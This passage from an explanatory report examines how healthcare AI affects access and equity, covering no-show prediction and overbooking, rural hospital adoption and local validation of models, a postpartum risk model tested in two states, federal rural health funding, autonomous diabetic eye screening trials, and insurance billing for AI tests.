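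An objective based on race also does little for a White patient who misses appointments because he has no car. A clinic could use the same approach to protect patients who lack transport or work unpredictable shifts, but it would first have to ask patients about both and record the answers.

### A hospital that ruled out overbooking

In 2020, Murray, Wachter and Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, described a model for predicting no-shows that Epic supplied with its health-record software. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* reports that the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The researchers worried that overbooking based on this score would divert care from people who were already marginalised. They rebuilt the model without personal characteristics but concluded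 that the problem remained, since a patient may have missed earlier visits because they could not take time off work.

They decided to use the score only to help patients attend. In the 12 clinics that adopted it, no-show rates were on average 9% lower than a year earlier. This is a relative fall, equivalent to going from 20% to 18.2%. There was no control group, so the fall could have had other causes. Other clinics still use such scores to fill slots, and Flagel calls overbooking a common application.

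### Calls, rides and video visits

Several studies have compared high-risk patients who received extra contact with similar patients who did not. The table combines results collected by Flagel and in Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues' *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* with results from *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (2026) and *From prediction to practice*.

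| Extra contact | Size of study | Missed with contact | Missed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder calls, primary care | 2,247 patients | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| Calls from a patient navigator, cancer care | 4,425 appointments | 7.2% | 13.1% |
| Calls from schedulers, MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2022 | 5,840 patients | 33% | 36% |
| Automated calls as well as texts, Penn Medicine, 2024 | 59,994 patients | 9.6% | 11.3% |
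| Reminder calls before MRI scans, 2023 | 734 appointments | 21.9% | 22.0% |

The MetroHealth trial comes closest to supplying a missing conversion factor. *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (Case Western Reserve University, 2023) reports that schedulers could offer transport or a telehealth visit when patients mentioned an obstacle during the calls. Among Black patients, the no-show rate was 36% with the calls and 42% without, a larger gap than among patients overall. The trial tested the calls and the offers together, so it cannot show how much the rides contributed.

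Some patients need only a reminder. Before its trial of automated reminder calls, Penn Medicine asked 186 people why they had missed an appointment. The most common answer, from 22%, was that they did not know they had one. The calls let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule. The share of appointments completed rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, with the largest increase among Black patients. Penn then adopted the calls, and the improvement lasted through six months of follow-up.

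Fewer no-shows do not always mean that more patients get care, because some patients cancel instead. Oikonomidi and colleagues judge that reminder calls to high-risk patients probably reduce no-shows but probably do not increase attendance. With enough notice, the clinic can give a cancelled slot to someone else, but the patient who cancelled still has not seen a doctor.

Help may also fail to benefit the patients who face the most obstacles. The navigator in the cancer trial spoke English and Spanish and called patients to discuss anything that might keep them from coming. The effect was significant for patients with Medicare or commercial insurance, but not for those with Medicaid, those paying for their own care, or those whose language was not English. These subgroups may have been too small to show an effect.

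Video visits spare patients the journey and require less time off work. *Telemedicine Reduces Missed Appointments but Disparities Persist* (2024), an observational study of an American safety-net health system, found that patients missed fewer appointments with telemedicine, though disparities remained. Patients who chose video may have been more likely to attend anyway, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

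*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) describes how an English hospital trust struggled to help patients at high risk of missing appointments. In a 2024 pilot, clerical staff were supposed to call these patients and ask whether they needed transport or an interpreter. Most staff did not use the script, and some calls lasted only 20 seconds. When one patient asked for transport, a manager said the patient would have to arrange it. Some staff avoided calling people who did not speak English, and observers thought others were skipping names that did not look British. No-show rates fell significantly in three of the nine services in the first phase, but all three were also trying other ways to reduce absences.

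### Empty slots and the patients who could use them

Clinics can make a serious case that overbooking improves access. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that when someone misses an appointment, another patient may already have been refused one because the schedule looked full. In the invented example, a clinic that never double-books has no room for Cara, even though its doctor will be idle for an average of 18 minutes of the hour. She might well prefer an appointment with a one-in-four chance of a half-hour wait to no appointment at all.

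The evidence that overbooking delivers this benefit is thin. *Preventing patient absenteeism*, a study using US Veterans Affairs data, estimated that predictive overbooking could have raised capacity use from 62% to 97% with few overflows, but this was a calculation from past appointments. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three controlled studies of overbooking, covering 31,766 appointments, and rated the certainty of any effect on attendance as very low. At an Italian MRI clinic, hourly revenue rose by 15.4% and waits rose by about six minutes, though the latter increase was not significant. At an American endoscopy clinic, days with overbooking ran about half an hour longer.

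The endoscopy trial still offers the best support for the clinics' argument. Researchers used the predictions to find half-days when a patient would probably miss an appointment, and invited other patients to take a "fast track" place without a fixed time. Patients who accepted got an appointment within two weeks instead of waiting more than 30 days, but they risked a long wait on the day or having to rebook. The odds of accepting were about twice as high for African American patients as for White patients. The extra capacity reached a group that often has less access to care, and the patients who risked a long wait had agreed to it.

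At MetroHealth, a third of the high-risk patients still missed their appointments after the extra outreach. A clinic with similar rates could call patients first and then offer the remaining gaps to volunteers. Every study in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review compared its intervention with usual scheduling, so none shows whether outreach or overbooking gets more people seen for the same money.

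## Hospital AI in rural areas

Many rural patients rely on one small hospital, so hospital AI can help them only if that hospital can get the software and use it well. The hospital may not have a tool, may be unable to check whether a tool works on its own patients, or may use one that developers trained on people unlike them. Rural hospitals have adopted AI more slowly than urban ones and test it less. The evidence on training data is more mixed. A model built from births in New York City ranked rural mothers in South Carolina and Florida by risk only slightly less accurately than other mothers, but it overstated risk in both states until researchers adjusted it.

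### Which hospitals have AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey to estimate that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI within their record systems, for instance to write up a visit. Another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. The table breaks this down by the company that supplies the record system and by type of hospital, including critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural hospitals that receive extra federal support.

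| Hospitals in 2024 | Used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 35.5% | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 18.2% | 56.4% |
| Critical access | 24.0% | 15.9% | 60.1% |
| Part of a hospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% | 68.8% |
| Record system from Epic | 48.8% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Record system from Oracle | 15.6% | 22.8% | 61.7% |
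| Record system from Meditech | 14.3% | 33.9% | 51.7% |
| Record system from CPSI/Evident | 3.0% | 5.0% | 91.2% |

The widest gaps in hospitals' current or planned use of generative AI are between record vendors. When Everson and colleagues compared hospitals with similar vendors, size, ownership and experience with AI, rural and critical access hospitals were about as likely as others to use generative AI or plan to. The share using it or planning to was still 22 percentage points higher among hospitals with Epic than among those with Oracle.

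This suggests that a rural hospital with the right vendor can keep up. Rural patients may still be at a disadvantage, since being small, remote and short of money may be why a hospital has a cheaper record system and little experience with AI. The unadjusted gap of 10 points is the more relevant figure for patients, who go without the tool whatever the reason their hospital lacks it.

Adoption then rose quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The 2024 survey had asked only about AI within the record system, and the comparable figure for 2025 is 61%. That is still nearly double the 2024 figure, and more than the 56% that would have been reached if every hospital had kept to its plans.

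Richwine and colleagues compared otherwise similar hospitals and found that critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, such as a model that warns of sepsis, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. They give no separate share for rural hospitals. They suggest that generative AI spreads more easily because many of its uses do not depend on well-organised patient data. An AI scribe, the most common use, writes a note from a recording of the visit, whereas a sepsis model needs vital signs and laboratory results in a form it can process. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use either kind of AI.

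In the AHA's 2024 survey, which asked every hospital the same question, 56% of rural hospitals and 81% of urban ones had predictive AI in their record systems. That 25-point gap is large enough to worry about, but some comparisons make it look larger than it is. Healthcare Brew's *Rural healthcare crosses fingers for AI investment, reimbursement* (2025) compares a figure of 8% for rural hospitals with 65% for all hospitals. The 8% comes from a market research firm's survey of 972 rural staff and leaders about "AI-driven analytics", while the 65% comes from an AHA survey that counted any predictive model.

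Hospitals also need reliable broadband to run software hosted elsewhere, and patients need it at home for remote monitoring. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) lists broadband and electronic records among the technologies on which rural areas have lagged. It is unclear how often a poor connection, rather than a lack of money or staff, keeps a hospital from using AI.

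### Testing a tool on local patients

A hospital that buys a model still needs to know whether it works there, because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how their staff respond to alerts. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the same kind of sepsis tool reduced deaths in one setting and made no difference in another.

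Many hospitals do not test their predictive models for accuracy or bias. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with such models had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. According to Everson and colleagues, these figures were 65.6% and 52.9% in 2024, and about a third of hospitals with predictive models did not routinely test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor the models once in use.

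Rural hospitals are less likely than urban ones to test their predictive AI. By a slightly different count of the 2024 answers, 60% of rural hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of it for accuracy, compared with 75% of urban ones. For bias, the figures were 50% and 61%. Independent hospitals had the lowest rates, at 41% for accuracy and 31% for bias. Multiplying the adoption rates (56% rural, 81% urban) by the accuracy-testing rates gives 34% of rural hospitals and 61% of urban ones that had predictive AI and had tested most or all of it for accuracy.

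More staff would not entirely solve this, because small hospitals also have too few patients to check a model's accuracy. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) lists patient volume, expertise and money among the things many rural hospitals lack. Suppose a hospital delivers 100 babies a year, and its model predicts that 12 of the mothers will come back within a month, but only nine do. The model may be overstating risk by a third, or the hospital may have had a lucky year, since a count of nine is compatible with a true average from about 4 to 17. Even five years of births, with 45 returns against 60 predicted, would barely settle the question. If 20 such hospitals pooled one year's data, they would have 180 returns against 240 predicted, and the range would be about 155 to 208, so the model would clearly be wrong.

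Gulamali and colleagues propose a hub-and-spoke network, in which large hospitals, universities and companies help smaller hospitals choose, test and monitor AI. They want governments to fund this before requiring every hospital to validate its tools, because hospitals that cannot do the testing would otherwise have to give up AI. They cite as a precedent the federally funded centres that helped medical practices adopt electronic records from 2010. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of such a system, compared with 58% of non-participants.

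Practices that sought help were probably already keener on electronic records, so that comparison probably overstates the centres' effect. Some authors also come from organisations that could serve as hubs, and their partnership is already running a pilot. The statistical case for pooling doesn't depend on any of this. But waiting for the network also carries a risk, because hospitals are already using tools that nobody has checked on their patients. Requiring vendors to run pooled tests across their small customers would put less of the burden on hospitals.

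### Where the training data come from

In 2020, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz found that the US patient data used to train image-reading models came mostly from a few states. Developers have since built models on much larger collections, such as Epic's Cosmos, but these may still underrepresent rural patients. Nearly half of US hospitals use a record system from a company other than Epic, and small vendors' customers presumably contribute little to Epic's database.

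Brown and Davis looked for every study published since 2010 on developing, testing or using AI in rural American healthcare. Of the 2,792 search results, 26 qualified. Twelve of these were about data or research infrastructure, and 14 were about predictive models. Among those 14, the review lists only one that tested its model on patients from a different place and two that used a clinical trial. None of the 26 studied generative AI. Half mentioned a lack of data or of people and tools to analyse it.

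The review found 26 studies in 15 years, which is very few given that about 43 million Americans live in rural counties, by one common definition. But it covers only published research, and hospitals can use tools that no one has written about. The clearest example is generative AI, which critical access hospitals have adopted almost as readily as similar hospitals elsewhere, even though the review found no research on how it performs in rural settings.

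Brown and Davis give two reasons why a model trained in cities may work poorly in rural areas. Some groups of patients may be too rare in the training data for the model to learn about them, and the data may leave out exposures that matter mainly in rural areas, such as pesticides. Rural patients who put off a long journey to a doctor may also have diagnoses missing from their records, as people with delayed care did in the All of Us study.

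Hospital closures make these problems worse. When a rural hospital closes, its patients lose any AI it had and the staff who might have tested it, and the hospital stops producing local records for future models. Some patients will next be recorded at a distant emergency department that has little of their medical history.

### A New York model and rural mothers

These are reasons to expect models to fail outside cities, but few researchers have checked whether they do. In *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use*, Glazer, Lindley and colleagues (2026) did so for a model they had built from New York City births. When a mother leaves hospital after giving birth, the model estimates how likely she is to return within 30 days, either to the emergency department or as an inpatient. A hospital could use the estimate to decide who gets extra follow-up.

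The researchers applied the model to 183,836 births in South Carolina and 696,963 in Florida between 2016 and 2019, using birth certificates linked to hospital discharge data. Rural residents accounted for 25,958 of the births in South Carolina and 22,813 in Florida. About 9% of these rural mothers returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with just over 7% of all mothers in each state.

The table gives the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks mothers by risk. "Original" means the New York model, unchanged except for one or two inputs that the new states did not record. "Refitted" means the researchers kept the same inputs but re-estimated their weights from each state's data.

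| | South Carolina, original | South Carolina, refitted | Florida, original | Florida, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mothers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Rural residents | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Mothers with Medicaid | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Black mothers | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

In New York, where researchers built the model, its AUC had been 0.69 for all mothers and 0.65 for Black mothers. The unchanged model performed almost as well overall farther south, and it ranked rural mothers about as well as it had ranked Black mothers in New York. This is good evidence against assuming that a model trained in a city will fail elsewhere, although an AUC of 0.69 is modest.

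The sizes of the predicted risks were less accurate. The model overestimated risk in both states, especially for the mothers it ranked highest. This is surprising, because mothers in those states returned more often than mothers in New York (7.4% and 7.2%, against 5.7%). Glazer and colleagues see signs of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned quirks of the New York data along with real patterns.

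Most of the correction came from changing the model's intercept, the constant in every mother's score. The model is a logistic regression, like the diabetes model, so lowering the intercept by 0.4, say, would multiply everyone's odds by e^−0.4 = 0.67. A predicted risk of 12% would become 8.4%, and one of 6% would become 4.1%. The mothers' ranking by risk would stay the same, and so would the AUC. A hospital that offers follow-up to the top tenth of its list would therefore choose the same people either way. But without the correction, a hospital that offers it to everyone above a 10% risk would choose too many people and might run out of nurses.

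A state has plenty of data for this adjustment, but the hospital with nine returns a year has too little and would need someone else to do it.

Glazer and colleagues expected distance to improve the predictions, so they added the driving time to the hospital and whether the mother lived in a rural county. Neither made a noticeable difference. One possible reason is that the model predicts hospital use, and a mother who lives far away may be more likely to develop a serious complication but less likely to make the trip for a milder one. These two effects could cancel out.

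The weights for insurance raise the same issue. The published New York equation gives a predicted risk of 9.2% for a first-time mother on Medicaid who had a caesarean and a hospital visit during pregnancy, has no other risk factors, and lives in a neighbourhood with an average mix of incomes and races (zero on the model's index). Her predicted risk would be 6.1% with private insurance and 5.8% with no insurance. Fewer than 1% of the New York mothers were uninsured, so the last figure is uncertain. But uninsured mothers may well avoid seeking care because of the bill, in which case the model would give a low score to someone who needs care but cannot afford it.

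The study also tested the model on rural residents, who did not necessarily give birth in rural hospitals. In Florida, two thirds of rural hospitals had no obstetric service, and in South Carolina more than a quarter of the hospitals that had one closed it between 2010 and 2022. Many of the rural mothers must have delivered in larger hospitals. Birth certificates are also unusually complete and uniform, so a model that relies on a small hospital's own records might not transfer as well.

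### What the rural health fund pays for

The federal government is now funding rural technology through the Rural Health Transformation Program, created by the same July 2025 law that introduced the Medicaid work rules. The program gives states $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025) compares this funding with the law's estimated $137 billion in cuts to federal Medicaid spending in rural areas over ten years. The program would offset a little over a third of those cuts, most of which come after its funding ends.

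States may spend the money on AI for clinical and administrative work, training in how to use it, remote monitoring, health apps and seed funding for technology companies. Tribble (2026) reports in *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist* that Louisiana's call for new technology drew more than 200 pitches from companies seeking between $250,000 and $3 million each. Nobody has yet published a total for AI spending.

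States can spend no more than 15% of an award from the fund on paying providers for care, 20% on existing buildings and infrastructure, and 5% on replacing electronic record systems that already met an earlier federal standard. First-year awards ranged from $147 million to $281 million, so the 5% cap allows about $7 million to $14 million for a whole state. This cap matters because the AHA surveys suggest that a hospital's record system largely determines which AI it gets. Under these limits, a state can buy a hospital an AI tool more easily than it can replace the old record system the tool would have to work with.

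Some of the money is going to equipment and care rather than software. The *Rural Health Transformation (RHT) Program* page on the government's Medicaid website lists awards from September 2026, including $8.7 million for ambulances and medical equipment in Montana and $13 million for behavioural healthcare and a mobile crisis service in South Dakota. The fund can also pay to recruit clinical workers who commit to five years in a rural area.

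Federal officials have been enthusiastic about AI. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators AI nurses could provide "concierge care" to rural patients. They also point to several reports that found little evidence that AI improves access to care or health in rural areas, and say it is unclear how well states will track the results of what they buy. CMS, which runs the fund, missed its 31 October 2026 deadline for announcing the second year's awards. The pace of the rollout may also be a problem. Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith (2026) report in *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* that Lori Foley, a consultant who works with health systems, said the speedy rollout did not "set anybody up for success".

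Others would put staff and services first. The hospital industry wants looser limits on payments to providers and on capital spending, which would benefit hospitals. Some residents have similar priorities. In Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400 people with a 25-bed independent hospital, more advanced care is at least an hour's drive away. Six people there told KFF Health News that the biggest problem in rural healthcare was its cost or the long waits caused by staff shortages. Six people are too few to represent rural opinion, but AI does not obviously fix either problem.

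Some AI may help rural hospitals keep their staff. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told Zionts and Tahir that AI was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. In *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*, from Becker's Hospital Review, doctors using an AI tool for their notes reported less after-hours paperwork, and some said they would consider leaving if they lost it. The same article describes an automated system at Sanford Health, a large rural provider, that raised the share of patients reached about appointments from 40% to 56%. These are hospitals' own accounts, without comparison groups, but the benefits are plausible and do not depend on a model having been trained on data from rural patients.

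Predictive tools depend more on staff. If a hospital uses the postpartum model to find mothers at high risk, a nurse still has to call them, and someone has to see those who are ill. A state that buys the model for a county with no obstetric service would do well to fund the nurse in the same grant.

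## AI eye screening in ordinary clinics, and who pays for AI tests

Doctors advise people with diabetes to have their eyes examined every year, but many go without because it means a separate trip to an eye specialist. An autonomous AI system, which gives a diagnosis without a doctor checking it, lets an ordinary clinic do the test during a visit the patient is already making. In a randomised trial in Baltimore, every young person assigned to the AI test had it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Patients who test positive still need to see a specialist, and the share who did ranged from 14% at a rural Indian clinic to 89% in a Thai study. Access to AI tests also depends on who pays. American insurers pay for the eye test, but several imaging companies charge women $40 or more to have AI read their mammograms.

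### Why people miss the yearly examination

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*). It often causes no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment can still prevent severe loss of sight.

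Huang and colleagues cite a study in which only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had a yearly eye examination. In smaller health systems and poor urban areas, the figure was 30–40%. Some patients don't know they need the examination, while others cannot spare the time for another appointment or have no transport. Most of these people already have a doctor who treats their diabetes but lack access to the eye examination.

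### How a clinic tests eyes without a specialist

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI eye-screening system, for adults with diabetes. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. A clinic staff member takes two photographs of the back of each eye, one centred on the point of sharpest vision and one on the optic nerve. The software checks the image quality and flags any photographs that need retaking.

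Within a minute of receiving usable images, the system reports either that disease is present and the patient should see a specialist, or that it is absent and the patient should return in 12 months. If the operator cannot get usable images after three attempts, the system reports that and the patient needs an ordinary referral. The test takes about ten minutes. In the trial that led to its authorisation, the system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

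### The ACCESS trial

Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested whether the system gets more people examined (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 2024). They enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two sites of the Johns Hopkins children's diabetes centre. All were due for screening and had gone at least six months without an eye examination. Nearly half had Medicaid.

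The researchers randomly assigned 81 patients to have the AI test on the spot. They referred the other 83 to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, explained why the examination mattered and gave them a handout on how to arrange it. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the test. In the referral group, 18 of the 82 patients analysed completed an examination within six months.

The 100% figure partly reflects the trial's design, since these patients had just agreed to take part and were already in the building. But only six of the 170 eligible patients declined to join, so few seem to have objected to the test. The 22% figure is perhaps more informative. Telling patients why they needed an examination and how to get one was not enough, which suggests that the extra trip was a large part of the problem.

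The AI reported disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have an eye disease, while referral patients did not know whether anything was wrong. Among everyone assigned to each group, 20% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group saw a specialist.

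The AI therefore directed specialist visits to patients who were more likely to need them, without increasing the number of visits. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated the system's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. With 25 positive results among 81 patients, those figures imply that 10 patients had the disease and 15 of the other 71 had false positives. The referral group probably contained about 10 cases too, but specialists found none in its 18 visits.

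Fifteen false alarms matter when a parent has to miss work to take a child to a specialist. The nine patients who did not see a specialist after a positive result were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, though with so few people the difference could be chance. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics. The FDA had not cleared the system for patients this young.

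### Johns Hopkins clinics with and without the system

Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing the same system in some of its adult primary care clinics in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared those clinics with clinics that never had the system, looking at the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye test. Each year's data cover more than 17,000 patients.

| Patients tested in the year | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
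|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Commercial and other insurance | 43.1% | 52.5% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| Paying for their own care | 42.2% | 44.7% | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

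After adjusting for patient differences, testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that got the system than at those that didn't. The increase was larger than average for Black patients and those with Medicaid, the opposite of the pattern with the spending-based risk score. This makes sense if these patients had been missing the examination because it required an extra trip.

The system did not help everyone equally. Testing rates barely changed among Asian patients, whose rate was already high, or among patients who preferred a language other than English. Patients who paid for their own care also gained little, though the AI clinics had fewer than 80 of them in either year. Across the AI clinics, 45.5% of patients still went untested in 2021, so the testing rate was far below the trial's 100%.

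Johns Hopkins did not choose the clinics at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years. The number of Medicaid patients at the clinics without AI fell from 646 to 332, so the apparent decline in their testing may partly reflect a change in the mix of patients. Nearly all the patients lived in cities. The study did not measure how many people with a positive result saw a specialist.

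### From a positive result to treatment

A patient with a positive result still has to find a specialist, get time off work, and pay for the visit and any treatment. Some of the benefit of screening can be lost at this step, as it was for Group B in the invented screening example.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies that measured how many patients completed a referral. The table also includes a rural clinic in Punjab, India, which *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) studied without a comparison group.

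| Place | Saw a specialist after AI screening | Saw a specialist in the comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (ACCESS) | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
| US, adults, 2021 study | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
| US, adults, 2023 study | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% | not given |
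| Punjab, India | 14% | none | about 1 month |

Pooling the six studies, Leigh and colleagues estimate that patients were 1.89 times as likely to complete a referral after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because the results vary so much. The two largest gains come from American studies that, like ACCESS, compared patients who had a positive result with patients who had received only a routine referral. In the 2021 American study, staff also phoned patients to schedule the visit, and the Thai system also sent text reminders. In one place, the review instead gives the Thai comparison figure as 77.3%, and with that figure the difference was not significant.

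The Rwandan trial most clearly shows the benefit of giving patients their results immediately. All its patients had AI screening, and the researchers randomly assigned the 275 who needed a referral to get their results either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Immediate results raised attendance at referral appointments by about 12 percentage points. A human grader in the clinic could provide the same benefit, as Leigh and colleagues acknowledge, but few clinics without an eye specialist have a grader.

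In Punjab, the clinic screened 343 people and referred 64. The researchers phoned a month later and reached 28, of whom nine had sought specialist care. Those nine are 14% of the people referred, but the true share could be higher because some of the people they could not reach may also have gone. Five of the nine, however, had gone to a facility with no eye services. Of the 19 who had not gone, 11 said it was harvest season. Others lacked time or family support, or depended on relatives for money.

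Ratti and Graves describe conversion factors of this kind, though losing days of a harvest is a different problem from being unable to leave an office. The software detected about 79% of the eyes that needed a referral. If 14% of the people it flagged reached a specialist, then about 11 of every 100 screened people who needed a specialist would have seen one. At that same rate, a perfect algorithm would raise the number to 14, while getting half of the flagged patients to a specialist with the existing software would raise it to about 40.

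Accuracy is still a concern where clinics use cheaper cameras or have patients with other eye problems. Before choosing software for Punjab, Duggal and colleagues tried several products on local patients and rejected an FDA-approved one because it raised too many false alarms. The product they installed detected only 26.5% of the eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight. It also accepted nearly every photograph, including some images of eyes with cataracts that human graders considered unreadable.

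Other systems have the opposite problem and reject many images. The 2023 American study used the same system as ACCESS, but 35% of its adult images were unreadable without drops to widen the pupils, compared with none in the trial of young people. In the Thai study in the table, the figure was 58.3%. Both studies counted at least some patients with unreadable images as needing a referral, and those patients left without the immediate answer the technology is supposed to provide.

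Larger programmes show that the software can work well in poorer countries. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that a system in a national programme in Thailand tested 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, with a specificity of 95.4%. The same review describes limited capacity to treat referred patients as an important constraint. In *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, Okwei (2026) reports a sensitivity of 77.5% for a smartphone-based system in Dominica and concludes that AI screening and remote support help most when programmes include human support.

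Few programmes track their patients through to treatment. At a South African health centre that used AI alongside other screening, an optometrist referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist, but *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* reports outcomes for only 25 of them. Seven had diabetic retinopathy, 11 had glaucoma and seven had cataracts. Six of the seven people with cataracts had surgery, so screening for one eye disease can lead to treatment for another.

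### Which AI tests have a billing code

An American clinic also needs to recover the cost of the camera and software. When it bills an insurer, it lists each service by a code from the American Medical Association's Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). A permanent code, called Category I, makes payment much more likely. A Category III code is a temporary code for new technology. It lets a clinic record that it used a tool but doesn't guarantee that an insurer will pay.

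Autonomous eye screening has had a permanent billing code, 92229, since January 2021. By December 2024, only one other machine-learning product had such a code, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. That product estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion U.S. insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes specific to AI (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*). They found 16 billable procedures, of which only four had more than 1,000 claims. AI analysis of heart scans had 67,306 claims, and the AI eye test had 15,097.

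The researchers then looked at 22,704 postal areas with at least one healthcare institution and counted those where anyone had billed for AI.

| Type of area | Areas with at least one AI claim | Other areas with at least one AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Has an academic hospital | 71% | 9% |
| Metropolitan | 14% | 3% |
| Median household income above $100,000 | 18% | 9% |

When the researchers considered all three features together, the odds of AI use were about 17 times as high in areas with an academic hospital, 5.2 times as high in metropolitan areas and 1.45 times as high in high-income areas. By the raw percentages, areas with an academic hospital were about eight times as likely to have an AI claim. The paper's phrase "17 times more likely" refers to the odds, which exaggerate the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common.

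Some of this concentration reflects where Americans get any kind of care. Metropolitan areas made up 89% of the postal areas with AI claims and 87% of those in a random sample of all claims. The difference by income is harder to explain this way, since 32% of the areas with AI claims had high incomes, compared with 17% in the sample. Heart scans also dominate the results, and a clinic can buy an eye camera far more easily than a CT scanner, so eye screening alone could be more evenly distributed.

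*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to the end of 2023 using MarketScan, a database of people with employer insurance. Billed uses of AI rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. But only 8,272 of almost 16 million eligible adults, or about one in 1,900, had any AI service over the six years. Three quarters of the uses were heart scan analyses.

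In that study, 89% of the patients who had an AI service lived in metropolitan areas. This is weak evidence of a rural gap, because most Americans live in such areas. People in health maintenance organisations, which usually limit patients to a network of doctors and require approval for more services, made up 12% of users. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of all members had such plans, so the figure does not show whether people in these plans were less likely to get AI. Both studies rely mainly on commercial insurance claims, so they provide little evidence about people with Medicaid and none about the uninsured.

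### How the size of the payment affects clinics

In 2021, Medicare paid $45.36 for the AI eye test. Wu and colleagues found a median rate of $127.81 in the contracts of Anthem, a large private insurer, in California and New York. If a clinic spent a hypothetical $20,000 a year on the camera, software and staff time, it would need about 441 tests a year to break even at the Medicare rate but only 157 at the private rate. A clinic with few diabetic patients, or few with private insurance, might reasonably decide not to buy the system. Wu and colleagues cite researchers who argued that clinics may lose money on every patient they test.

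A cheaper camera would make it easier for clinics to adopt AI eye screening. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of an updated autonomous system with a less expensive handheld camera. The system met its accuracy targets among 626 primary care patients, 45.7% of whom were Hispanic and 17.3% Black. At Johns Hopkins, patients with military insurance were still 21 percentage points more likely to be tested than those with Medicaid, so the paper goes too far in saying that autonomous AI "resolves" longstanding disparities where clinics adopt it. But the paper is right that uneven adoption is a separate problem, and it may also affect eye screening at the small rural hospitals that have been slow to adopt predictive AI.

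### Mammograms with AI for an extra fee

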